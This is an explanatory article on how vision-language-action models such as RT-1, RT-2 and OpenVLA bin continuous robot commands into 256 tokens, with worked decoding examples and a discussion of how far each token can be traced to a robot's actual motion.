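# Per-dimension uniform binning of robot actions and the tracing of tokens to motion

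## Robot actions, control frequency and action tokens

Per-dimension uniform binning turns robot commands into discrete symbols, so that a language model can output them in the same way as words. It divides the range of each number in a command into equal intervals, usually 256, and replaces the number with the index of its interval. Google's robot models RT-1 (2022) and RT-2 (2023) use it, as does the open-source model OpenVLA (2024). *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rival method and compares that method with binning, which it describes as the most common approach.

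RT-2 and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models (VLAs), a term that *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the spoon in the sink", and outputs commands for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work.

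### What a robot command contains

A typical robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints. The end effector, usually a gripper with two fingers, is at the far end. Three numbers specify the gripper's position and three more specify its orientation. A seventh controls the opening and closing of the fingers.

*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of 60,096 trajectories recorded on a low-cost arm. Each command has seven numbers, called action dimensions: three displacements of the end effector, three rotations and a gripper setting. Suppose lengths are in centimetres, angles are in degrees, x points forward and z points up. The command (1, 0, −0.5, 0, 0, 3, open) then moves the gripper one centimetre forward and half a centimetre down, and turns it three degrees about the vertical axis with the fingers open. RT-2 has the same seven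 dimensions, plus a flag the model uses to end the episode.

A robot arm's motors only turn joints, so software between the model and the arm must convert a command such as "move the gripper one centimetre forward" into joint angles, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. Alternatively, the model can command the joints directly. Both formats can describe the same movements, but Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identify a trade-off between them in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*. Commands for the gripper, called end-effector commands, correspond well to what a camera sees, but they depend on a solver that becomes numerically unstable in some arm positions. Joint commands avoid the solver but require the model to learn the arm's geometry.

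In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) commanded their two-armed robot, ALOHA, by joint position because standard inverse-kinematics solvers often failed in the poses that delicate work requires. An ALOHA command has fourteen numbers: six joint positions and a gripper setting for each arm. Each number is an absolute target, and a fast controller inside each motor drives the joint towards its target.

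A command is easier to read if it gives the gripper's movement rather than a joint angle. A reader can understand "half a centimetre down" by itself, but to work out where "joint 4 to 0.62 radians" will put the gripper, they also need the other joint angles and the lengths of the links.

### Control frequency and action chunks

A robot receives commands at a fixed rate, called the control frequency, and the time each command covers is called a timestep. A timestep lasts 200 milliseconds on Walke and colleagues' arm, which runs at 5 Hz, and 20 milliseconds on ALOHA, which runs at 50 Hz.

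Zhao and colleagues had six people with no experience of ALOHA teleoperate it at 5 Hz and at 50 Hz on the same hardware. Threading a zip tie took them 33 seconds on average at 5 Hz and 20 seconds at 50 Hz, and separating two plastic cups took 16 seconds at 5 Hz and 10 seconds at 50 Hz. Over both tasks, the slower rate added 62% to the time. The study measured human operators rather than a learned controller, and the participants could still do both tasks at 5 Hz. But a model that learns from human demonstrations depends on their quality, so researchers have good reason to record dexterous tasks at a high rate.

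Large models have difficulty reaching such rates when they produce each command separately. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three commands per second, and a version with 5 billion produced about five. Many newer systems therefore predict an action chunk, a sequence of commands for several future timesteps, from a single observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the model processes another observation.

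Chunks also limit the buildup of errors, a benefit unrelated to computing speed. A model that imitates demonstrations makes small errors, and each one takes the robot slightly outside the situations the model was trained on, which makes the next prediction worse. Chunks require fewer separate predictions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Zhao and colleagues varied the chunk length of their own model, which was fast enough to run at every timestep. Averaged over four simulated settings, it succeeded 1% of the time with single commands and 44% with chunks of 100, which at 50 Hz is two seconds of movement. Longer chunks did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute partly to the robot's failure to react to events during a chunk.

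A chunk can be pictured as a table with one row per timestep and one column per action dimension. One second of movement takes 35 numbers for a robot with seven action dimensions at 5 Hz, and 700 for a robot with fourteen dimensions at 50 Hz.

Relative commands, or deltas, can be measured from different starting poses within a chunk. In a step-wise scheme, each displacement starts from the pose that the previous command should have reached. In a chunk-wise scheme, every displacement starts from the pose at the beginning of the chunk. Feng and colleagues show that a step-wise error carries over into every later pose of the chunk, so the worst-case total error grows in proportion to the chunk's length, while a chunk-wise error affects only its own timestep. On a real arm, the chunk-wise scheme did better on all three tasks they tried. How far the effect of one wrong value spreads therefore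 depends on the choice of starting pose, which is separate from how actions are tokenized.

### Why a language model needs discrete actions

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which in text are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, for instance the most probable, and appends it to the sequence, and the model computes a new set of probabilities with that token as part of its input. This is autoregressive decoding. For an observation $o$ (the images and the instruction) and tokens $T_1, \dots, T_n$, the model represents the probability of the whole sequence as a product:

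$$p(T_1, \dots, T_n \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}, o)$$

Every factor is a distribution over a finite list, but a displacement can take any value in a range. Before such a model can output a command, someone must choose a finite set of symbols to represent the continuous values. A tokenizer turns recorded commands into tokens for training, and a detokenizer turns the model's tokens back into commands for the robot.

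Developers can also avoid the problem by not using action tokens. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes VLAs that generate discrete tokens from those that attach an extra network, called an action head, which outputs continuous values directly. RT-2 used tokens because they let Brohan and colleagues train a vision-language model on robot data and web data together, with one output format for both and no new parameters.

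*OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a detokenizer total if it maps every possible token sequence to a valid chunk of commands. Binning has this property, total decodability, because every interval index corresponds to a value of its dimension. Under a scheme without it, the model can produce a sequence that doesn't decode into valid commands.

Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, use "action token" more broadly, for anything a VLA generates on the way to a movement, including written plans, program code and images of the goal. Here it means only a discrete symbol that expresses part or all of a command.

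### Three tests of traceability

Token-to-motion traceability means being able to tell which commanded number a token sets and at which timestep. It consists of three tests, each of which a tokenizer can pass or fail independently.

The position test is whether a token's place in the sequence identifies one action dimension and one timestep. With one token per number, it does if the reader knows the order. *TOAST* (2026) describes two orders. Timestep-major order lists every dimension of one timestep before moving to the next timestep, while dimension-major order lists every timestep of one dimension before moving to the next dimension. If a chunk has five timesteps and seven dimensions, the 17th of its 35 tokens sets the displacement along z at the third timestep under timestep-major order, and the rotation about x at the second timestep under dimension-major order.

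To pass the value test, a reader must be able to turn a token into a number without looking at the other tokens. Suppose a scheme uses two tokens for each number, one for a coarse range and one for a position within that range. The second token fails the test because the reader needs the range from the first token to turn a position such as "a quarter of the way up" into a number.

Locality requires that changing one token, with the others held fixed, changes only one commanded number. The two-token scheme meets this requirement because both of its tokens affect the same number. With one token for each complete seven-number command, the results are reversed, because a reader with the codebook can look up each token by itself but replacing one token may change all seven numbers.

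The test holds the other tokens fixed because locality is a property of the detokenizer rather than the model. During autoregressive decoding, a different third token becomes input to the fourth prediction, so the model may then produce a different fourth token too. The test also checks only the commanded numbers, not the resulting motion. With step-wise displacements, changing one number moves the gripper's target at every later timestep of the chunk, but the tokenizer still passes because the other numbers in the table have not changed.

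All three tests require that action tokens drive the robot, which is no longer true of every VLA that has them. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which action tokens serve only to train the vision-language model. When the robot runs, the system discards the model's token predictions and a separate network generates continuous commands, so the robot's motion can't be traced to a token.

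### What tracing is good for

Suppose an arm drops a cup, and the log shows that the gripper opened at the third timestep of a chunk. Any robot can keep such a log, whatever kind of model controls it, and the log alone may be enough to determine whether the command or the hardware was at fault. Some safety measures don't need tokens either. For example, software can cap an excessive displacement regardless of what produced it.

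With per-dimension binning, an investigator can trace a command such as "gripper open, third timestep" to the single prediction that set it. The probabilities for that prediction show whether "closed" was almost as likely as "open" or very unlikely. The investigator can then move the cup or reword the instruction, repeat the prediction, and see whether the model produces the same token. If one token affects forty numbers, its probability can't be read as the probability of a particular gripper command.

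People want to trace tokens to motion because they can inspect little else about how a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces its actions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, argues that a robot that cannot give the grounds for its actions is harder to debug and to trust. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) still describes the internal mechanisms of VLAs as largely a black box. Some researchers have begun to study those mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) takes existing methods for finding meaningful components inside language models and applies them to a VLA. A traceable token gives such work a well-defined endpoint, one number in one command, but it does not explain why the model produced that number. An auditor who treats the trace as an explanation will be overconfident.

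Binning produces long sequences because it uses one token for each action dimension at each timestep. One second of movement takes 35 tokens at 5 Hz with seven dimensions and 700 at 50 Hz with fourteen, and ordinary autoregressive decoding generates them one at a time. At 50 Hz, a joint hardly moves between timesteps, so its consecutive tokens carry much the same information. Pertsch and colleagues report that models trained on such sequences do badly on fast, dexterous tasks. Their solution, also used in many later papers, is to compress the action chunk into fewer tokens that each affect several dimensions or timesteps.

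*ActionPiece* (2026), which proposes a compressed tokenizer, criticizes binning for representing each coordinate and each timestep separately. That separation also lets binning pass the three tests. The open questions are how much an engineer or auditor learns from these tokens, and whether a robot can keep using them without being too slow or too clumsy for its work.

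## How RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA turn an action into tokens

Two earlier models had given every number in a command its own token. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a small language-model architecture, the Trajectory Transformer, on recordings of simulated robots. They split the range of each action dimension into 100 intervals and did the same with the robot's state and rewards. Using a token for each number made the sequences long, but they accepted this because the model could then learn a distribution of any shape rather than only a bell curve.

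In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to Gato, a DeepMind model that captions images, plays Atari games and stacks blocks with a real arm. Gato's text tokens are numbered 0 to 31,999, and its 1,024 intervals for continuous values are numbered 32,000 to 33,023. RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA use 256 intervals, but they differ in how they set the range, which tokens they use and whether one action token depends on another.

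### The algorithm

Developers start by choosing a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $h$ for each action dimension, usually from the training data. Software rescales a recorded value $a$ so that the bounds become −1 and 1:

$$x = \frac{2(a - l)}{h - l} - 1$$

If $a$ lies outside the bounds, $x$ falls below −1 or above 1, and clipping replaces it with the nearer of the two limits. The next step divides the range from −1 to 1 into $N$ equal intervals, numbered from 0, and finds the one that contains $x$:

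$$k = \min\left(N - 1,\ \left\lfloor \frac{N(x+1)}{2} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The minimum matters only when $x$ is exactly 1, which would otherwise land in an interval that does not exist. To decode, the detokenizer takes the midpoint of interval $k$ and undoes the rescaling:

$$\hat{x} = -1 + \frac{2k+1}{N}, \qquad \hat{a} = l + \frac{(h - l)(\hat{x} + 1)}{2}$$

PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer* implements this version. With 256 intervals, it encodes the action values −1, 0 and 1 as tokens 0, 128 and 255.

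Each interval number then needs a token in the model's vocabulary, and the tokens of a command need a fixed order. During training, the model learns to give a high probability to the tokens of the recorded command. The cross-entropy loss measures how far it falls short:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}, o)$$

A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 tokens has a loss of about 5.5 per token, and one that gives the recorded token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded token. If the model puts the other 0.1 on the neighbouring interval, a fraction of a millimetre away, the loss is the same as if it had put it at the opposite end of the range. The loss therefore contains no information about which tokens stand for similar displacements, and the model has to learn this from the demonstrations.

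Treating actions as tokens also gives developers a simple measure of progress, the share of action tokens the model predicts correctly. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that performance on real robots kept improving until this share passed 95% on the training data. Language models typically pass through their training data once or twice, but the final OpenVLA run made 27 passes. Token accuracy stayed low throughout on DROID, a large dataset, and the developers removed DROID for the last third of training.

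### Three formats for a command

| | RT-1 | RT-2 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 35 million | up to 55 billion | 7 billion |
| Tokens per command | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Bounds | limits of each variable | minimum and maximum | 1st and 99th percentiles |
| Tokens used | separate action tokens | number tokens or 256 rare tokens | last 256 tokens of Llama 2 |
| Action tokens depend on earlier ones | no | yes | yes |

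RT-1 (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) controls a robot with an arm on a wheeled base. Each action has seven variables for the arm and gripper, three for the base (two for position and one for heading) and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the episode. The model sends three commands per second.

RT-1 predicts all eleven tokens from the images and the instruction alone, so each factor $p(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}, o)$ in the formula for autoregressive decoding becomes $p(T_i \mid o)$. This saves time, but the model can't represent correlations between dimensions for a given input. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle by moving left and turning left, and the other half by moving right and turning right. RT-1 can learn that left and right are equally likely for each dimension, but not that the move and the turn should be in the same direction.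 If it sampled each token separately, half of its commands would combine a move to one side with a turn to the other.

RT-2 has no variables for the base. It writes its seven action dimensions and the end-of-episode flag as eight integers separated by spaces, with the flag first and the displacement along x second. Brohan and colleagues give the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which has only seven numbers. With one missing, a reader can't tell whether 128 is the displacement along x or along y, because a token passes the position test only if every token before it is present.

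The choice of tokens depended on the vision-language model that RT-2 was built on. One version uses PaLI-X, whose vocabulary has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so interval 128 uses the token for "128". The other uses PaLM-E, which has no such set of tokens, so the developers took the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary and trained the model to use them for actions instead.

RT-2 can still answer ordinary questions in words, so it could output a word when the robot needs a number. To prevent this, RT-2 can choose only valid action tokens during decoding when the prompt asks for a robot action. For other prompts, it can use the whole vocabulary.

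OpenVLA builds on Llama 2, a language model from Meta whose tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens. That is too few for 256 intervals, so the developers followed the PaLM-E approach and overwrote the last 256 tokens in the vocabulary, which are the least used. They calculated the loss only on action tokens.

OpenVLA's published decoding code handles invalid tokens differently from RT-2. It requests one token for each of the robot's action dimensions, converts each token number into an interval number, and moves any out-of-range result to the nearest valid interval. Every token therefore decodes to a valid value, but an ordinary word in place of an action token would become the largest positive value of that dimension. A well-trained model should rarely produce such a word. If it did, the decoded command would look like a normal, rather large movement, so an investigator would need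 the original tokens to spot the fault.

Later researchers have kept the format for robots with more joints. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to the two-armed ALOHA robot (appendix on tokenization). Five commands of fourteen numbers each become 70 tokens, each standing for a number from 0 to 255. The robot's current joint positions go into the prompt as another 14 tokens, encoded the same way. For simpler tabletop tasks with two-dimensional commands, the paper uses two tokens per dimension, a plus or minus sign followed by a number from 0 to 10. That allows 21 values, and the number token fails the value test because a reader also needs the sign.

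### A one-centimetre movement in OpenVLA

OpenVLA's code departs slightly from the general algorithm by placing 256 equally spaced edges from −1 to 1, inclusive. These edges enclose 255 intervals, so there are 255 midpoints to decode to, although the paper describes 256 bins. The documentation for PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, which reproduces the mapping, also gives 255.

To encode a rescaled value, the tokenizer counts the bin edges at or below it and subtracts that count from the vocabulary size, 32,000. Larger values therefore get smaller token numbers. For example, −1 becomes 31999, 0 becomes 31872 and 1 becomes 31744.

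Suppose the bounds for displacement along x are −0.03 and 0.04 metres, and a demonstration contains a displacement of 0.01 metres. Rescaling gives

$$x = \frac{2(0.01 + 0.03)}{0.07} - 1 \approx 0.143$$

There are 146 edges at or below 0.143, so the token is 32000 − 146 = 31854. To decode it, the software subtracts the token from 32,000, gets 146 again, and looks up the midpoint of the 146th interval, which is 0.1412. Undoing the rescaling gives

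$$\hat{a} = -0.03 + \frac{0.07 \times 1.1412}{2} \approx 0.00994 \text{ metres}$$

The robot receives a command of 9.94 millimetres instead of 10. Any displacement between about 9.80 and 10.08 millimetres would produce the same token and the same command.

A value of exactly 1 has all 256 edges at or below it and becomes token 31744, while a value just under 1 becomes 31745. Both decode to 0.996, because the 256 edges form only 255 intervals and there is no 256th midpoint. Token 31744 is not rare in training, because every value clipped to 1 receives it, which is about 1% of values when the upper bound is the 99th percentile. The model therefore learns to distinguish two tokens that produce the same command, and the probability of that command is the sum of the two tokens' probabilities.

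The gripper value is usually not rescaled. In a published copy of OpenVLA's configuration, the settings for one dataset rescale the first six dimensions but not the seventh, the gripper. A gripper value of 0 then becomes token 31872 and decodes to 0, while a value of 1 becomes token 31744 and decodes to 0.996. The PyTorch version can apply a threshold afterwards, so that the gripper receives one of two settings rather than a value just short of fully open or closed.

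### Rounding error and outliers

The rounding error has a simple upper limit. Each interval has a width of $(h - l)/N$ in the original units, and no point in an interval is further than half its width from the midpoint. For any value within the bounds,

$$|a - \hat{a}| \le \frac{h - l}{2N}$$

With a range of 0.07 metres and 255 intervals, the limit is 0.14 millimetres. The error in the example was 0.06 millimetres.

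The largest rounding error grows in proportion to the range, so a few extreme values in the training data can widen every interval. Suppose almost all displacements lie between −0.03 and 0.04 metres, but a few reach 0.4 metres in either direction. If the bounds are the minimum and maximum, each interval is 3.1 millimetres wide and the largest rounding error is about 1.6 millimetres, more than eleven times the earlier figure. Only about 22 of the 255 intervals cover the robot's normal displacements.

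Real data can be much worse. The same OpenVLA configuration lists a maximum of 22.09 for the second action dimension of one dataset, whose mean is 0.006. With the minimum and maximum as bounds, each interval would be at least 0.086 wide. The range from −0.03 to 0.04 would fit into one interval, or two if an edge fell inside it, so the model could barely represent ordinary movements.

For this reason, *OpenVLA* sets the bounds at the 1st and 99th percentiles. It reports that RT-2 used the minimum and maximum. Clipping at the percentiles alters about 2% of the training values in each rescaled dimension, so up to 12% of commands could contain at least one altered value across six dimensions. The half-interval limit doesn't apply to these values. In the example, a demonstrated displacement of 0.05 metres would decode to 0.0399 metres, an error of about 10 millimetres. The model also can't command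 a displacement larger than 0.0399 metres, even when the situation clearly requires one.

Janner and colleagues had tried another remedy three years earlier. They compared equal-width intervals with quantile intervals, which each contain the same number of training values and are therefore narrower where data are common. On most of their simulated walking and running tasks, the two did about equally well. On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, equal-width intervals scored 40.8 and quantile intervals scored 95.0. Janner and colleagues attribute the gap to the wide range of velocities, which made the equal-width intervals too coarse to reproduce the expert's precise movements. The result is direct evidence that a stretched range can badly degrade a controller's performance, though it doesn't test action tokens alone, because their model also tokenized the robot's state.

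OpenVLA uses percentiles only to set the two ends of the range, then divides that range into intervals of equal width. The limit on rounding error is therefore the same for small and large movements, unlike with quantile intervals, whose widths can vary.

Gato compresses large values before dividing the range. Where values don't already lie between −1 and 1, Reed and colleagues apply mu-law encoding, a logarithmic formula from audio processing. *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation* (2022) follows their protocol and gives the formula as

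$$f(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \times 256 + 1)}$$

Values between −1 and 1 make up less than 0.5% of the range from −256 to 256, but this transformation expands them to 45% of the transformed range. Extreme values can still be represented, but with larger rounding errors.

### Why bins did better than regression

An alternative to bins is regression. The model outputs the displacement itself, and training minimizes the squared difference from the recorded value. Regression avoids rounding, but it handles disagreement between demonstrations badly. Suppose half the demonstrators move a gripper 2 centimetres left to get past a bottle and half move it 2 centimetres right. The average, zero, minimizes the squared error but sends the gripper into the bottle. A model with bins can give a high probability to each of the two displacements and almost none to zero,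 and the decoding rule then picks one of the two.

Brohan and colleagues tested this on RT-1 by replacing its bins with a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with one peak. In another version, they kept the bins but made each action token depend on the ones before it. The table gives success rates on training instructions, on new instructions, with distracting objects in view, and against new backgrounds. It then gives the time the network took to produce a command.

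| Version | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Distractors | Backgrounds | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 97% | 76% | 83% | 59% | 15 ms |
| Continuous Gaussian actions | 68% | 43% | 37% | 35% | 16 ms |
| Autoregressive actions | 85% | 71% | 67% | 65% | 36 ms |

The Gaussian version did much worse in every column and was no faster. Brohan and colleagues say it did worse because bins can represent several peaks in each dimension.

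The autoregressive version complicates that explanation. It can represent several peaks and learn which ones belong together, so if conflicting demonstrations were the main difficulty, it should probably do at least as well as RT-1. It did worse on everything except new backgrounds, where its six-point lead over 22 tasks is little more than one task. The demonstrations may seldom have required the model to coordinate its choices across dimensions, or the autoregressive version may have been harder to train. The ablation can't distinguish between the two.

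RT-1's developers dropped the autoregressive version because it more than doubled the inference time without improving performance. At 36 milliseconds per command, it was still within the 100 milliseconds they had allowed the network. RT-2 and OpenVLA, which are built on language models, went back to autoregressive decoding.

Other comparisons are less favourable to bins. Brohan and colleagues also trained two earlier designs on RT-1's data: Gato, shrunk to about RT-1's size, and BC-Z, which outputs continuous actions. Gato succeeded on 65% of seen tasks and BC-Z on 72%, but on unseen tasks Gato succeeded on 52% and BC-Z on 19%. The two designs differ in much besides their action format, so these figures mainly show that bins don't guarantee a good controller.

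*A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation* provides a closer test. It uses Gato's encoding with 1,024 intervals to compare models that output discrete actions, averages over the intervals, or continuous values. Contrary to RT-1's result, continuous values did better than discretized actions, which the researchers tentatively attribute to approximation error. The two findings are compatible if the value of bins depends on the data. Binning always loses some precision, and its benefits outweigh that loss only where a single peak describes the demonstrations poorly.

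The Gaussian in RT-1's ablation was also a weak baseline by later standards. Diffusion policies output continuous actions too, but they start from random noise and refine it over several steps, which lets them represent many peaks without rounding. RT-1's result is therefore evidence against a single Gaussian rather than continuous actions in general. *OpenVLA* compares its model with one such method, Diffusion Policy, and reports a 20.4% advantage for the fine-tuned OpenVLA. But OpenVLA had been pretrained on web data and 970,000 robot episodes, while Diffusion Policy was trained from scratch. OpenVLA's advantage was clearest on tasks with several objects, where the robot had to identify the one the instruction meant. Pretraining is a likelier cause of this advantage than the action format.

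The case for tokens in *OpenVLA* is largely convenience. A standard vision-language model can become a robot controller with few code changes, and developers can reuse the software that already trains such models at scale. That argument would hold even if a diffusion head produced slightly better movements from the same data.

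## From one token to the movement of the robot

A chain of conversions turns an action token into motor commands, and most of these conversions need information that the token doesn't contain. Suppose OpenVLA controls the arm from BridgeData V2, and the first of the seven tokens it outputs is 31808. The table traces that token from the model's output to the arm's movement.

| Stage | Token 31808 | Information needed |
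|---|---|---|
| Action dimension | displacement along x | order of the dimensions |
| Interval | 192nd of 255 | vocabulary size |
| Rescaled value | 0.502 | number of intervals |
| Physical value | 1.41 cm | the dataset's bounds and its units |
| Controller target | 1.41 cm further along x | starting pose and direction of the axes |
| Joint motion | varies with the arm's pose | joint angles, link lengths and the solver |
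| Executed movement | what the arm achieves before the next command | timestamps and measured positions |

An investigator whose log lacks one of these items can't get past the row above it.

### From a token number to centimetres

Finding the interval takes one subtraction, but it's easy to subtract from the wrong number. OpenVLA's configuration file lists a vocabulary of 32,064 entries, made up of Llama 2's 32,000 plus 64 entries of padding. The model's decoding code, published on Hugging Face, removes the padding first. An engineer who writes a separate log reader without this step will get 256 for this token instead of 192. If the reader clips out-of-range values as OpenVLA does, it will report the highest interval, and the log will show a 1.4-centimetre command as 2.8 centimetres.

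The next conversion, from a rescaled value to a physical one, depends on the dataset because each of the 27 datasets OpenVLA learned from has its own bounds. A published copy of OpenVLA's configuration lists these bounds, and the user has to pick a dataset by name before the code will decode anything. The table gives the physical value for token 31808, in first position, for five of the datasets.

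| Dataset | Bounds for the first dimension | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | −0.029 to 0.028 | 0.014 |
| RT-1's data | −0.225 to 0.178 | 0.078 |
| DobbE | −0.011 to 0.010 | 0.005 |
| FMB | −0.826 to 1.000 | 0.545 |
| IAMLab pickup and insert | 0.315 to 0.647 | 0.565 |

If the values are in metres, the same token moves the BridgeData arm 1.4 centimetres and RT-1's robot 7.8 centimetres. But the configuration doesn't list units, and metres can't be right for every row. A tabletop arm doesn't move half a metre in one timestep, so the FMB values probably use the controller's own scale. The IAMLab bounds are both positive, and a robot can't keep moving at least 30 centimetres forward at every timestep, so these bounds look like absolute positions. In that case, the token specifies a target position rather than a distance to move.

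The code stops if the user gives a name that isn't in the file, but it can't detect a name that belongs to another robot. With RT-1's statistics, the BridgeData arm would receive a command to move 7.8 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, or 39 centimetres per second. Every token would still decode, and the command would have the right sign and format.

Some tokens have no effect on the robot's motion. In the statistics for a dataset recorded on a Fanuc arm, the 1st and 99th percentiles of rotation about y are both zero, although a few demonstrations contain rotations of two degrees in either direction. Undoing the rescaling multiplies by the difference between these bounds, which is zero, so all 256 tokens decode to no rotation, however much probability the model assigns to any one of them.

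Users often add their own conversions. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Verify openvla in robosuite*, a user decodes OpenVLA's output with the BridgeData statistics and sends it to a simulated arm of a different make. The script multiplies the three displacements by 100, because the user assumes that one unit of the simulator's input is one centimetre, and rescales the gripper value from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 1. Token 31808 then becomes an input of 1.41. If the simulator accepted inputs only up to 1, it would cut the movement to one centimetre, as it would for every token that decodes to a higher value. An investigator would need both the script and the model to explain the shortened movement.

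Robots differ in whether a positive number opens or closes the gripper, so the PyTorch version of the tokenizer has a setting that flips the sign of the gripper command. When a robot drops a cup, someone reading the log needs to know this setting to tell whether the model commanded the gripper to open.

### Why every sequence decodes

Liu and colleagues treat total decodability as a requirement because a model can generate any sequence of tokens, including sequences that no demonstration contains. Binning meets this requirement because it decodes each position separately. Any of the 256 action tokens is valid in any position, so a command is valid if it has the right number of action tokens. For seven dimensions, all $256^7$ possible sequences, about 72 quadrillion, can be decoded. Some compressed tokenizations, such as FAST, lack this guarantee.

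The argument requires the model to output only action tokens, and the right number of them. RT-2 restricts its vocabulary so that it can output only action tokens, while OpenVLA clips invalid tokens.

OpenVLA's code doesn't fully enforce the second condition. It sets a maximum of seven new tokens, then takes the last seven tokens of the prompt and output combined. If the model produced only four action tokens and an end-of-text marker, those seven would include the last two tokens of the prompt. The code would read those two as the displacements along x and y, and the model's x token as the displacement along z. The other three action tokens would also shift two places, and the end marker would set the gripper. All seven would decode to valid numbers, so a check on the decoded command would miss the fault, but a check on the length of the output would catch it. A trained model should very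 rarely stop early.

The bounds also limit how far a valid command can move the gripper in one timestep, to about 6.4 centimetres with the BridgeData statistics and about 35 centimetres with RT-1's. This limit applies to each command separately and does not depend on the surroundings, so a valid command can still push the gripper into the table or specify a position outside the arm's reach.

### A token for the gripper, not for a joint

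In RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA, six arm tokens set the displacement and rotation of the end effector, and a seventh token is for the fingers. OpenVLA's seven output numbers therefore don't correspond to the seven joints of the Franka arm that its developers used for their fine-tuning experiments. Brohan and colleagues took RT-2's encoding from RT-1, and *OpenVLA* restricts its training data to single-arm datasets with end-effector control.

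A small example shows the difference. Take an arm that moves in a plane and has two links, each one metre long. The shoulder angle $\theta_1$ is the angle between the first link and the x axis, and the elbow angle $\theta_2$ is the angle between the second link and the direction of the first. The tip of the arm is at

$$x = \cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2), \qquad y = \sin\theta_1 + \sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

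For small changes in the angles, the tip moves by approximately

$$\Delta x = -\big(\sin\theta_1 + \sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)\big)\,\Delta\theta_1 - \sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\Delta\theta_2$$

$$\Delta y = \big(\cos\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)\big)\,\Delta\theta_1 + \cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\Delta\theta_2$$

Suppose a token decodes to a move of 0.01 metres along y and none along x. With the shoulder at 0 degrees and the elbow at 90, the equations reduce to $\Delta x = -\Delta\theta_1 - \Delta\theta_2$ and $\Delta y = \Delta\theta_1$. The shoulder has to turn by about +0.01 radians and the elbow by about −0.01.

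With the shoulder at 45 degrees and the elbow still at 90, the equations become $\Delta x = -1.414\,\Delta\theta_1 - 0.707\,\Delta\theta_2$ and $\Delta y = -0.707\,\Delta\theta_2$. The same token turns the shoulder by about +0.007 radians and the elbow by about −0.014. In both poses one token moves two joints, and the amounts depend on the arm's current pose.

Some poses make the joint motion much larger. If the shoulder is at 0 degrees and the elbow at 10, the arm is almost straight. Pulling the tip back by one centimetre along x then bends the elbow by about 0.09 radians, or five degrees. In a real arm, the motors may be unable to turn that fast, in which case the gripper will lag behind its target even though the token encodes a move of only one centimetre.

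On a Franka arm, the tokens also leave the elbow's position undetermined. Six numbers fix the gripper's position and orientation, but the arm has seven joints, so it can swing its elbow while the gripper stays still. Many sets of joint angles therefore satisfy the same command, and the solver's rules determine which one the arm uses. To explain why the elbow hit a shelf, an investigator needs those rules as well as the tokens and the starting pose.

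A token stands for a joint when the model's commands are joint positions. The binned policy for a simulated ALOHA robot in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* works this way. An investigator can trace its arm tokens to motors without a solver, but the gripper's motion depends on the arm's pose. In the two-link arm, a shoulder turn of 0.01 radians moves the tip 1.4 centimetres in both 90-degree poses. The tip moves diagonally back and up when the shoulder is at 0 degrees, and straight back when it is at 45 degrees.

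The better format for tracing depends on what went wrong. End-effector tokens are easier to compare with a camera image of a missed grasp, and joint tokens are easier to compare with the record of an overheated motor.

### Commanded time and executed time

A token's timestep is only its place in a schedule. When the arm moves depends on how long the model takes and how the controller handles a late command.

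*OpenVLA* uses two kinds of control. With blocking control, the robot completes each command before the model predicts the next. With non-blocking control, a new command can arrive while the arm is still carrying out the previous one. Suppose a non-blocking controller receives a command to move 1.4 centimetres, and the arm has covered 1.1 when the next command arrives. The same tokens can then produce different movements, depending on where the controller measures the new displacement from. If it measures from the previous target, the arm makes up the missing 3 millimetres during the next timestep, but if it measures from the arm's actual position, they are lost.

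An experiment in *OpenVLA* suggests how much timing can matter. Storing the model's weights with 8 bits each instead of 16 to save memory slowed it to 1.2 commands per second on the hardware used, whereas the BridgeData demonstrations came from a 5 Hz non-blocking controller. Success over 80 trials fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, although the 8-bit model predicted the tokens of recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the 16-bit model.

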